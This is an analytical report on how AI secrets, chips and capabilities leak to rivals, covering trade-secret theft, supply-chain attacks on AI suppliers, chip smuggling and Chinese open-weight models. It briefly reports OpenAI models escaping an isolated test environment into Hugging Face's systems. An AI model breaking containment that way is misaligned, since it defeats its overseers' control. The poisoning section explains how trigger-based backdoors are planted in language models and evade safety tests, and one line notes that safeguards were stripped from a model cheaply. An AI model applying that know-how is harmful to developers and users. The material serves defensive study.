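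Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts, half of the verdict, because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit China's government. Prosecutors had used Ding's application to a Chinese state talent programme as evidence, but the ruling covered the months when he was copying the files, and he applied only in late 2023. The trade-secret convictions stand, but Ding is appealing.

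In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the usual range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The US Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a Californian company and pleaded guilty to a single trade-secret count. Gong's files concerned missile detection for the US government, which may explain much of the difference. Still, a sentence of under a year is a weak deterrent for someone who hopes to found a valuable company.

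The government can also sanction those who might profit from stolen secrets, including foreign companies that American courts cannot reach. In October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to the theft, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes them as Ding's business network. The State Department had already sanctioned a Russian broker and two companies in February over secrets stolen from another American firm. That was the first use of a law against such thefts, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

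Public cases are a poor guide to how much staff leak. Ding left a record of uploads that prosecutors could show a jury, but an employee who explains a method to a new employer leaves no such record. Congress has also paid less attention to this route than to others. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP listed eight findings about how China obtains AI technology, and none concerned leaks through staff.

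### Fewer people or better vetting

A company can reduce leaks by telling fewer people a secret or by choosing and monitoring those people more carefully. A simple model shows how the two compare:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If 1,000 people know the secret, the chance of a leak within a year is about 63%. Vetting that halved each person's chance of leaking it would reduce this to 39%, whereas limiting the secret to 50 people would reduce it to 5%. In practice, limiting the group would help less than this, because a spy would concentrate on those 50.

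Google appears to have shared some of its secrets widely. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports Ding's lawyers' argument that many of the documents were open to a broad range of employees and contractors. The jury convicted him anyway, but wide access makes theft easier and lets a defendant argue that the documents were not trade secrets.

Dividing up knowledge also slows research. AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, and a team that cannot see another team's failed experiments may repeat them. At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments cannot belong to any other compartment or work on the secrets from home, and they might have to live on site. Companies also have to restrict their AI tools, because a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal one team's methods to another.

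### Foreign-born researchers

ISL5 would limit certain insights to people who have a national security clearance or have passed an equivalent check, and would end routine sharing with foreign staff. American AI companies employ many researchers born abroad, including in China, so this rule could exclude some of the people who developed the methods. Those who felt under suspicion might leave for a foreign competitor and take their knowledge with them.

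Nationality is also a crude way to identify thieves. Ding is a Chinese national with permanent residence in the United States, but Gong has both American and Chinese citizenship, so a rule against foreign nationals would not have excluded him. Monitoring how staff use files applies to everyone equally and is better suited to thefts like Ding's. ISL3 includes software that monitors for unusual file access and blocks suspicious transfers. Such software would have had almost a year to detect Ding's uploads. RAND thinks leading developers can probably begin introducing ISL3 measures now, and says defence contractors already work under similar constraints. These measures would do much less to stop a researcher from passing on methods in conversation.

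### Whether secrecy is worth it if ideas spread anyway

Rivals often work out the same ideas for themselves. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, although others may stay valuable for years. Customers can also see some ideas in the product. Once a company sells a model that reasons step by step before answering, its competitors know that the approach works and can try to reproduce it.

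However, even a short delay has value. At the rate of progress RAND cites, a six-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much computing power (2^(6/8)). A stolen recipe could also save a competitor months of searching for the right settings, even if it already knows the idea works. But the 1.7 figure is for a lead in methods as a whole, and a company gains much less by keeping any single idea secret.

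Secrecy also harms the whole field. Researchers published the transformer and RLHF, and other companies and universities built on both. If Google had kept the transformer secret, China might have progressed more slowly, but so would Google's American competitors. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes and study safety problems.

The case for ISL2 and most of ISL3 is therefore strong, because these measures would make a theft like Ding's harder at moderate cost. The strictest levels make sense only for a few methods that are very valuable, invisible in the finished product and unlikely to be rediscovered soon. A company has to pick those methods before it knows how long they will stay secret, and it needs years to prepare the buildings and staff for ISL5.

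## Software, data and suppliers that AI laboratories depend on

An attacker who cannot break into an AI laboratory can try one of its suppliers. Laboratories install open-source packages that outsiders maintain, often run their models on a cloud company's servers, and rely on contractors to write much of their specialised training data.

An attacker may want to steal secrets, which gives a rival a copy and leaves the original intact, or to tamper with a model. Tampering changes how the model behaves, perhaps only in situations the attacker has chosen, and the developer may keep selling it without noticing the change.

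| What comes from outside | What a thief could get | What a saboteur could change |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source packages | Passwords and access keys, then code | The software that trains or runs a model |
| Cloud services | Weights, code and customer data | Stored files and security settings |
| Data contractors | Training data and research plans | The examples a model learns from |
| Chip firmware | Weights and data during processing | The chip's calculations and its other protections |
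| Data-centre equipment | Unencrypted network traffic | Power, cooling and connections |
| Other companies' models | Users' data, if the model's developer hosts it | Answers and program code |

### The LiteLLM compromise

Programmers build most software from packages that other people publish online, and their systems often fetch new versions automatically. A malicious update to a popular package can therefore run on computers at thousands of companies.

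This happened on 24 March 2026 to LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build system did not require a specific version of it. The system also ran every step in one shared environment that held permanent publishing passwords. The attackers apparently used the scanner to take those passwords and then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

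FutureSearch (2026) was the first to report the problem to PyPI, the public index that distributes the package, and PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes. Programmers and automated systems typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. At 3 million a day, even 40 minutes would bring more than 80,000 downloads. The malicious code collected passwords and access keys, which a thief can use until their owner replaces them. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000.

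One victim was Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed the breach nine days after the attack, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claims to have taken as much as four terabytes, including source code, and has published samples. Mercor has not confirmed what the gang took. According to unconfirmed reports, the stolen data include customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

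If those reports are right, the breach exposed some of the research methods that laboratories try to keep from their own staff. A contractor's instructions can reveal which skills a developer is trying to teach its next model and how the developer grades the answers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations.

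### Two incidents at OpenAI

A week after the LiteLLM attack, someone compromised Axios, a widely used programming library. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that its process for signing Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version. Computers use a digital signature to check that an app comes from OpenAI, so a thief with the signing certificate could pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway. It blamed its own settings, which did not specify an exact version of the software or require a wait before using a new release.

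Six weeks later OpenAI disclosed a second incident, in which malicious versions of TanStack, another set of programming tools, had infected two employees' devices. *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, which researchers also link to the LiteLLM attack. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace certificates again. It found no sign that the attackers had reached customer data or altered its software.

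OpenAI had started blocking very new packages after the Axios incident, but the new settings had not yet reached the two infected devices. The company has not disclosed how quickly it noticed either attack.

In all these cases the malware was designed to steal credentials, and no company has reported a change to a model. Most of the evidence for tampering comes from experiments. But a package that can read passwords on a machine can often also change its files, so a more patient attacker could use the same route for sabotage.

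### Keeping malicious software out

The simplest defence is to accept only an exact version of each package and check its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) notes that customers who used its official ready-made installation were not affected by the attack because it fixed the package versions.

Waiting a few days before accepting a new release would also have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM. However, a delay postpones urgent security fixes, and it works only if someone else installs the release first and notices the problem. An attacker could respond with code that does nothing for its first few weeks.

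Signatures prove who published a program, but not that it is safe. The LiteLLM attackers published with the company's real credentials, and the Axios malware ran inside OpenAI's signing process. LiteLLM is therefore separating its tests, security scans and publishing, so that a compromised tool in one cannot read the passwords used in another. It is also replacing permanent passwords with ones that soon expire.

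A laboratory can go further and cut its most sensitive systems off from the internet. This protects secrets better than it protects the model from tampering, because a malicious package on an isolated network cannot easily send out what it steals but can still corrupt a training run. Isolation can also fail. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that the company calls highly isolated and entered Hugging Face's systems.

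Supplier audits are the main defence against a breach like Mercor's. Atlantic Council (2025) recommends a "Know Your Supplier" approach for everyone who provides or handles AI data. Audits are much harder to arrange with the volunteers who maintain many open-source packages, because they have no contract with the laboratory and may not know it uses their work.

The draft SL5 standard calls for isolated networks, signed code and supplier reviews, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues propose that a laboratory keep an inventory of its suppliers, rank them by how critical they are, and assess them continuously. Contracts would pass the same security requirements on to subcontractors. If a laboratory could not trust any available version of a critical component, it would build its own.

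### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model by planting poisoned examples in the text it learns from. These can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a name. In a 2025 experiment with models of up to 13 billion parameters, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, however much clean data the researchers added.

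*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned training data take effect. The researchers told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. Another copy was trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

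Their explanation is that the number task and the name always appear together in the poisoned lists. Training cannot tell which of them goes with German and mostly credits the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, so they rule out the task and leave the name. The researchers express this in a simple model:

share of the behaviour learned = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises the result to 76%, close to what the experiment found. Adding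 unrelated data instead (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The team trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tests, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. When the model later received that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. That rate rose to 15.7% when four-fifths of the training examples were clean. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed close to what it was before this training, so an ordinary safety test could have missed the change.

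Apart from a simple image classifier, the researchers tested only two small language models, and they added the poison during fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. They have not shown the effect in a leading model or in the main stage of training. The finding is still a problem for a laboratory that checks each supplier's data separately, because a delivery that looks harmless and has no effect in a trial run could create a backdoor once the laboratory mixes it with similar data from elsewhere. Testing the finished model would reveal the backdoor only if the testers happened to use the trigger.

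Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing marks that identify where data came from, such as a supplier's template, before mixing it. Under the SL5 standard, laboratories would hold all outside data in a separate area until software and human reviewers had screened it. They would record which version of the screening software they had used, so that they could repeat the check when detection improves. Thiergart and colleagues admit that today's best methods are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

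### Chips and data-centre equipment

Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. It also runs the chip's security features, so an attacker who can change the firmware can disable those features. Under the SL5 standard, AI chips would accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer. Before accepting a delivery, the laboratory would test a sample of chips, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned code. It would also inspect critical hardware with X-rays and electrical tests.

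These checks are weaker against someone who alters a chip during manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a change could bypass every other protection, and they want chipmakers to guard against tampering from the design stage onwards. A laboratory cannot do this itself because companies such as TSMC own the factories.

Some of the equipment in data centres besides AI chips is Chinese. Chinese companies are among the largest makers of lithium batteries, which provide backup power, and of optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for fibre cables. A compromised battery controller could cut the power, although it never handles model weights. A transceiver carries data and could in principle copy or interrupt it. Encrypting traffic between chips, as the SL5 standard requires, would make copies useless to a spy but would not prevent interruptions, so operators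 also need spare parts from another supplier.

American agencies have begun to ban some foreign-made data-centre equipment. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, cites additions to the Federal Communications Commission's Covered List of communications equipment that the government considers a security risk. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). Operators seldom publish lists of their parts, so outsiders cannot tell how much Chinese equipment American AI data centres contain or how much of it could reach sensitive data.

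### Chinese open-weight models in American products

American companies also build products on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), the committees' Republican chairmen compare this trend to the spread of cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment through American telephone networks. Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace that equipment.

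The committees examined three companies' use of Chinese AI models. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 customer exchanges a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and this became public only after an outside developer recognised the underlying model. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, now plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

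Total use of Chinese models is hard to measure because a company can download one without paying or telling anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' finding that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading public collection. Many downloads are only trials, so this figure is a rough guide to how many products contain Chinese models.

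*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an online service. A company can also run an open-weight model on its own servers, so its data need not go to China. The committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces that risk, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026). Hugging Face ran a model from China's Z.ai on its own servers to investigate the July breach because American models refused to analyse the attack records.

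Running a model on local servers does not protect a company from behaviour built into the model. The committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects, and they warn that ordinary tests may miss such problems. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of their report "a bit handwavy" because any AI system could have flaws that are hard to detect. He points out that DoorDash already treats its models' answers and proposed actions as untrusted and checks the model files' hashes.

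Research on backdoors supports the committees' doubts about testing, and a Chinese developer may come under pressure from its government, though Uren is right that American models can have hidden flaws too. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. A bad summary of a customer's complaint does little damage, but a programming model can put security flaws into the software of every company that uses it.

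The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model could take six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. A Chinese developer cannot withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded, though it can stop publishing new ones or charge for them. But a telephone company knows where its Huawei equipment is, while a Chinese model can end up inside another product under a new name.

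The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi from the start. A ban would not stop hackers from downloading the same models, another danger the report describes. Researchers cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

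Uren and the committees agree that the United States needs competitive open-weight models of its own. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison the committees used, behind six Chinese models, so a company that gave up Chinese models today would usually have to accept a weaker model or pay more for a closed one.

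## How to find gaps and rank them

Many of the known gaps were discovered by luck. An outside developer recognised a Chinese model inside Cursor, researchers found TSMC's die in a Huawei processor, and an informant exposed the last shipments in Operation Gatekeeper. Governments and companies can also search systematically, but each method works much better for some kinds of gap than for others.

| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
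|---|---|---|
| Inventory of known routes | Legal gaps and routes with court cases | Routes that have left no public record |
| Following one item through every stage | Checks that rely on someone's word | Routes on which no goods move, such as rentals |
| Comparing trade records | Large physical flows | Goods under a false description |
| Expert scoring | Attacks that nobody has detected yet | How often attacks happen |
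| Hired attackers | Weaknesses that work in practice | Attacks the testers cannot or may not try |
| Informants | Fraud that looks correct on paper | Legal gaps and thefts without a witness |

### The House committee's eight findings

The broadest public inventory is the April 2026 report of the House Select Committee on the CCP. It lists eight findings:

1. China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment.
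2. It buys large numbers of advanced AI chips legally.
3. Its companies use restricted chips through the cloud.
4. Its factories keep restricted machines running, because nobody can easily check the machines or stop their servicing.
5. Its chip designers get around foundry checks through shell companies.
6. Smuggling networks bring in restricted chips.
7. Its developers copy American models through large-scale fraud.
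8. Weak enforcement and small penalties do not deter violations.

The committee lists equipment sales, chip sales and rentals under "What China Can Buy" and everything else under "What China Must Steal". It admits that it uses "steal" loosely. The second category includes servicing by Dutch engineers, which is legal for many of the machines, and distillation, which is not in itself a crime. Prosecutors could not stop either without new rules, so a list sorted by remedy would group both with rentals.

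The committee recommends a measure for each finding but does not rank them. Weak enforcement helps keep several of the other routes open, so it is not a separate route. The list omits stolen model weights and software tampering, and the committee mentions the Google engineer only as an example of weak deterrence. Inventories also go out of date. In April the committee wrote that there were no restrictions on cloud access, and seven months later BIS introduced some.

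The committee found part of its evidence in sellers' advertisements. One Chinese wholesaler of access to American models supplied more than 70 smaller resellers and handled over $1 million of usage a day. Reporters had found smuggled chips in a similar way. Searching open markets works when sellers need to attract strangers, so it would not reveal a state that steals a model for its own use.

### Following a chip from sale to delivery

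*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, 2024), a study for the think tank CSIS, instead follows a single item, chips, through four stages of smuggling: buying them, getting them past customs, leaving the port and passing through other countries. It rates 11 tactics by how likely they are to escape detection. Carrying chips on the body rates low, while buying from small resellers with little capacity to check customers rates high.

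Harithas concluded that smuggling becomes harder to detect at each stage, so the authorities should act before the goods leave the first port. Harithas proposed a list of approved sellers and shipping companies. The shipping companies would report monthly to BIS any consignments that had not arrived within two to four weeks.

Later cases support the focus on the first sale, because Hsu deceived Lenovo about his customers and Company-1 allegedly deceived Super Micro. But the monthly reports would probably not have exposed Company-1, whose servers allegedly arrived as declared and then left in unmarked boxes. The ratings are one analyst's judgements, not measured detection rates. Some of the tactics come from the drug trade, including submersible boats, which have not appeared in any major chip prosecution.

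Harithas also argues that smugglers become much harder to detect when they combine tactics. Basic probability suggests the opposite. If a shipment must pass five independent checks, and each has a 20% chance of stopping it, the chance of passing all five is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Each extra step therefore adds risk for the smuggler, unless the checks depend on one another. One convincing false document may satisfy the seller, the shipping company and the customs officer, and the chance of passing all five checks then stays close to 80%. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly used some of the same dummy servers for the company's auditors and for US government inspectors. Following an item through every stage is most useful for finding checks that look separate but rely on the same evidence.

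### Comparing records

Comparing two countries' trade statistics can reveal goods that only one of them recorded. Suppose Malaysia reports $500 million of server exports to Hong Kong, while Hong Kong reports $800 million of server imports from Malaysia. The difference may have a harmless cause, such as shipping costs, delays or different rules for goods in transit, but it gives investigators a place to start.

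The method works poorly for AI chips because customs categories are broad. The international code for processors, which Harithas uses as an example, covers ordinary processors as well as AI chips. Smugglers also lie about what they are shipping. According to the House committee, the Gatekeeper network declared its chips as "adapters". If both countries record the same false description, their figures match and the comparison won't reveal the smuggling.

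Analysts can also compare the computing power China seems to have with the amount it seems to use. A large difference would suggest that they had overlooked a route. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the known sources in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
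| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst, working independently and starting from how much computing power Chinese AI models need, also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the second figure depends on an assumption about how much of its capacity China uses. The analyst estimated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that it uses only 20% of its total capacity at any time, which gives 558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million. At 30%, the total would be about 1.9 million, and at 10%, 5.6 million. A route that supplied a million chips could go unnoticed within that range.

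### Experts and hired attackers

Thefts that leave no trace don't appear in records, so RAND asked experts which attacks are possible. In their study of research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed an attack route only if it passed five tests, including that it was feasible and required different defences from the other routes. This reduces double counting, but they warn that the list is incomplete and that real attackers usually combine several routes. Experts who score each route separately may rate them all as moderately dangerous and overlook an attack that combines them.

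A company can hire attackers to find out whether such a combination works. A successful test proves that the weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less. If 20 independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A determined state can try far more than 20 times. Hired attackers also have to obey the law, so they cannot blackmail an employee, even though RAND's experts feared attacks through people most. BIS could test chip distributors in a similar way by having officers pose as a new company placing a suspiciously large order.

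### Six criteria

A government cannot close every gap at once. Six criteria help to decide which should come first.

| Criterion | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability transferred | How much does the rival gain? | TSMC's dies were enough for over a million Huawei processors |
| Ease for the attacker | How much skill, money and time does it take? | Questioning a chatbot is easier than breaking into a data centre |
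| Chance of detection | Would anyone notice in time to act? | A leak in conversation leaves no record |
| Substitutes | Could the rival get the same thing elsewhere? | A distiller that one developer blocks can turn to another |
| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the transfer? | A cloud company can disconnect a tenant, but nobody can recall a stolen file |
| Cost of closing | What would companies, allies and officials lose? | A ban on DUV sales would reduce ASML's revenue |

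A gap's rank can change as substitutes become available. If China could make chips as good as Nvidia's in large numbers, smuggling would hardly matter. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade, even if Huawei keeps to its plans and China's memory makers reach their targets, so foreign chips should stay valuable to China for years.

How hard a gap is to close often depends on the physical item. CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy* notes that ASML sold only 53 of its most advanced machines in 2023 and that each fills 13 truck-sized containers, whereas 609 H100s fit into one freight box. It recommends concentrating enforcement where compliance is easiest to achieve. This makes sense on a small budget, but on its own it would leave the most damaging routes open when they are also the hardest to police.

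### Why the scores cannot simply be multiplied

Scoring each route from 1 to 5 on every criterion and multiplying the results has two problems. The scores only put routes in order, so a route with a 4 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one with a 2. The criteria also overlap. A route is easier for the attacker when detection is unlikely, so multiplying the scores for ease and detection counts the same advantage twice.

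Even real quantities give the wrong answer if they rise and fall together. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that enforcement is lax in half of all years and strict in the other half. Smugglers send 100,000 chips in a lax year and 90% get through. In a strict year they send 10,000 and 10% get through. Multiplying the averages gives 55,000 × 50% = 27,500 chips a year, but the true average is:

(90,000 + 1,000) ÷ 2 = 45,500

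The shortcut underestimates smuggling because smugglers send the most chips when they are least likely to lose them. A safer method is to estimate how much less a rival would have if a route closed, and compare that reduction with the cost of closing it. This requires estimates for every route in the same unit.

### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who researches smuggling, made such estimates for chips early in 2026, when he forecast how many B300-equivalents China would acquire that year. Each equals about 2.3 H100s by Epoch AI's method.

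| Route | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Legal imports, mainly H200s | 230,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 40,000 |
| Smuggling | 20,000 |
| Foundry orders through front companies | 2,000 |
| Total | 320,000 (90% range: 150,000–600,000) |

The four medians add up to 292,000, less than the total of 320,000, because the sum of medians generally differs from the median of the total when a few outcomes are much larger than the rest. Suppose two routes are each equally likely to supply 10,000, 20,000 or 60,000 chips, independently of each other. The median for each is 20,000, so the medians add up to 40,000. But the median of the nine equally likely combined totals is 70,000, because a high result on either route is enough to make the total large. Averages do add up (30,000 for each route and 60,000 for both).

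Grunewald also expected legal imports to make up about 60% of the total and Huawei about 25%. Dividing the medians by the total gives 72% and 13% instead. He probably calculated the shares in each simulated outcome and then averaged them, which would explain the difference. For example, if Huawei always makes 40,000 chips and imports are equally likely to be 30,000, 230,000 or 400,000, the import share is 43%, 85% or 91%. The average share is 73%, lower than the 85% given by the median import figure, because the outcome with few imports pulls the average down.

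### What happened in 2026

The accuracy of the largest figure depends on whether chips in Hong Kong count. Quaggin (2026) reports that Nvidia had shipped "very few" H200s by July, but the 600,000 reportedly stored in Hong Kong by November would be about 260,000 B300-equivalents, slightly more than Grunewald forecast. A developer in Beijing can't use those chips until China lets them in. If 50,000 had reached the mainland, they would amount to about 22,000 B300-equivalents, less than a tenth of the forecast.

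The forecast for Huawei looks too low. The company sold 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of the year. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, that is about 85,000 B300-equivalents if all were the older Ascend 910B and about 190,000 if all were the 910C. Part of the difference may be a matter of definition, because Grunewald was forecasting chips made in China. The House committee cites a finding that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had revealed stockpiled foreign components. It also cites an estimate that China's own memory production could support only 55,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, which is close to Grunewald's figure. Huawei may therefore have sold many chips that contained stockpiled foreign components.

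Nobody has yet counted the chips smuggled in 2026. Grunewald's figure of 20,000 would be about 90% below Epoch AI's median for 2025, which would make sense if legal H200s had replaced smuggled chips. But Beijing kept most of those H200s out, so Chinese buyers still had a reason to use smugglers. CNA reports that buyers turned to intermediaries and that servers with banned Blackwell chips were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. High prices show that demand exceeds supply, but the cause could be either growing demand or enforcement that reduced supply.

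The median forecast for foundry orders, 2,000, is the hardest to test, and readers are most likely to misread it. It may prove about right, since no case like Sophgo's has become public this year. But the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo were enough for roughly 290,000 B300-equivalents, at the conversion rate in the estimate the House committee cites. Although a low median means that a large order is unlikely in any one year, one such order would supply more than any other single route in the forecast. Ranking routes by their medians alone would put foundry orders last despite that risk.

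The total may still end up within Grunewald's range, because a larger-than-expected number of Huawei chips would partly make up for the H200s that never reached the mainland. A forecast of the total can therefore be right even when forecasts for individual routes are badly wrong, but a ranking depends on the individual routes.

Grunewald left out rented chips because the customer does not own them. This is a large omission, since a table of purchases would score renting at zero. He cited an estimate that a single cluster ByteDance rents from Oracle in Southeast Asia might reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents, more than his forecast for legal imports. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's AI computing power by over 60%.

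### How demand moves when a route closes

Buyers who lose one source look for another, so closing a route seldom reduces a rival's supply by the full amount that the route carried:

net reduction = chips lost on the closed route − chips replaced through other routes

In a hypothetical example, a country rents 60,000 chips a year, smuggles 30,000 and makes 10,000. If it had to, it could rent 30,000 more, smuggle 20,000 more and make 5,000 more.

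| Route closed | Chips lost | Chips replaced | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling only | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Renting only | 60,000 | 25,000 | 35,000 |
| Both | 90,000 | 5,000 | 85,000 |

Ending smuggling doesn't reduce the total number of chips here while renting stays legal, but it removes another 50,000 once renting is closed off. A measure's rank therefore depends on which other measures are in place, so governments should compare packages of measures as well as single ones. A measure with no net effect on numbers may still be worth something if the replacements cost more or work less well.

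There is some evidence of such shifts. Smuggling rose from 2024 to 2025, and Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to the ban on H20 sales in April 2025. When the United States lifted that ban in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall, although Beijing soon imposed its own restrictions on H20 imports. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent chips in the United States, the route BIS left open in November.

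Demand can also shift to a route with too little supply to meet it. Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and meet the export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed about half of these orders. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that Nvidia has told partners they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. For the three companies, that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, or at most about 90,000 H100-equivalents. The companies want the cards mainly for running trained models, so these would not replace an H200 cluster for training.

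### How the aim changes the ranking

American officials give several reasons for protecting AI, and each leads to a different order of priorities.

If the aim is to slow China's military, small quantities matter, because research institutes need far fewer chips than AI developers do. A smuggler who sells a few chips to such an institute may do more harm than one who sells many to an online shop.

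Total volume matters far more if the goal is to keep a commercial lead. Large rentals, licensed sales and memory production then rank higher, and so do research methods, although only a company with enough chips and engineers can use them.

For keeping dangerous models away from criminals, the gaps that rank first are stolen weights and models that anyone can download. Lithography machines and large shipments of chips matter little, because a criminal group needs only a capable model, a way to remove its safeguards and enough hardware to run it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques for adapting a finished model, because they need few enough resources for a small team to apply them to a public one. A gang would gain almost nothing from a better way to train a model from scratch, though it would be worth billions to a large developer.

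These aims can conflict. Allowing Chinese companies to rent chips gives American agencies a chance to watch what they do, which may help counter military use but reduces the US commercial lead. Anyone who ranks gaps without stating an aim is still choosing between these aims, but without explaining the choice.

### Visible and hidden gaps

Smuggling gets more attention than most other routes partly because it leaves evidence. Prosecutors can photograph relabelled servers and put a dollar value on them. The House committee could list six smuggling cases with dates, routes and sums of money, but it could not have made a similar list for methods that researchers described to a new employer.

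Counting known cases is misleading when detection rates differ. If investigators detect half of 100 thefts on one route and 2% of 1,000 thefts on another, the public sees 50 cases on the first and 20 on the second. The second route then looks less important, even though it has ten times as many thefts.

A single disclosure can also change an estimate considerably. The Super Micro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median estimate of the computing power smuggled in 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

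Even for smuggling, most of the total could be undetected. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Smuggling would hardly matter at 1% but would be among the most important routes at 40%. CNAS blames part of the uncertainty on BIS's lack of resources. It estimates that the profits from three smuggling cases reported in the press were probably more than double what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year. Because BIS can investigate only a few cases, it learns little about the rest.

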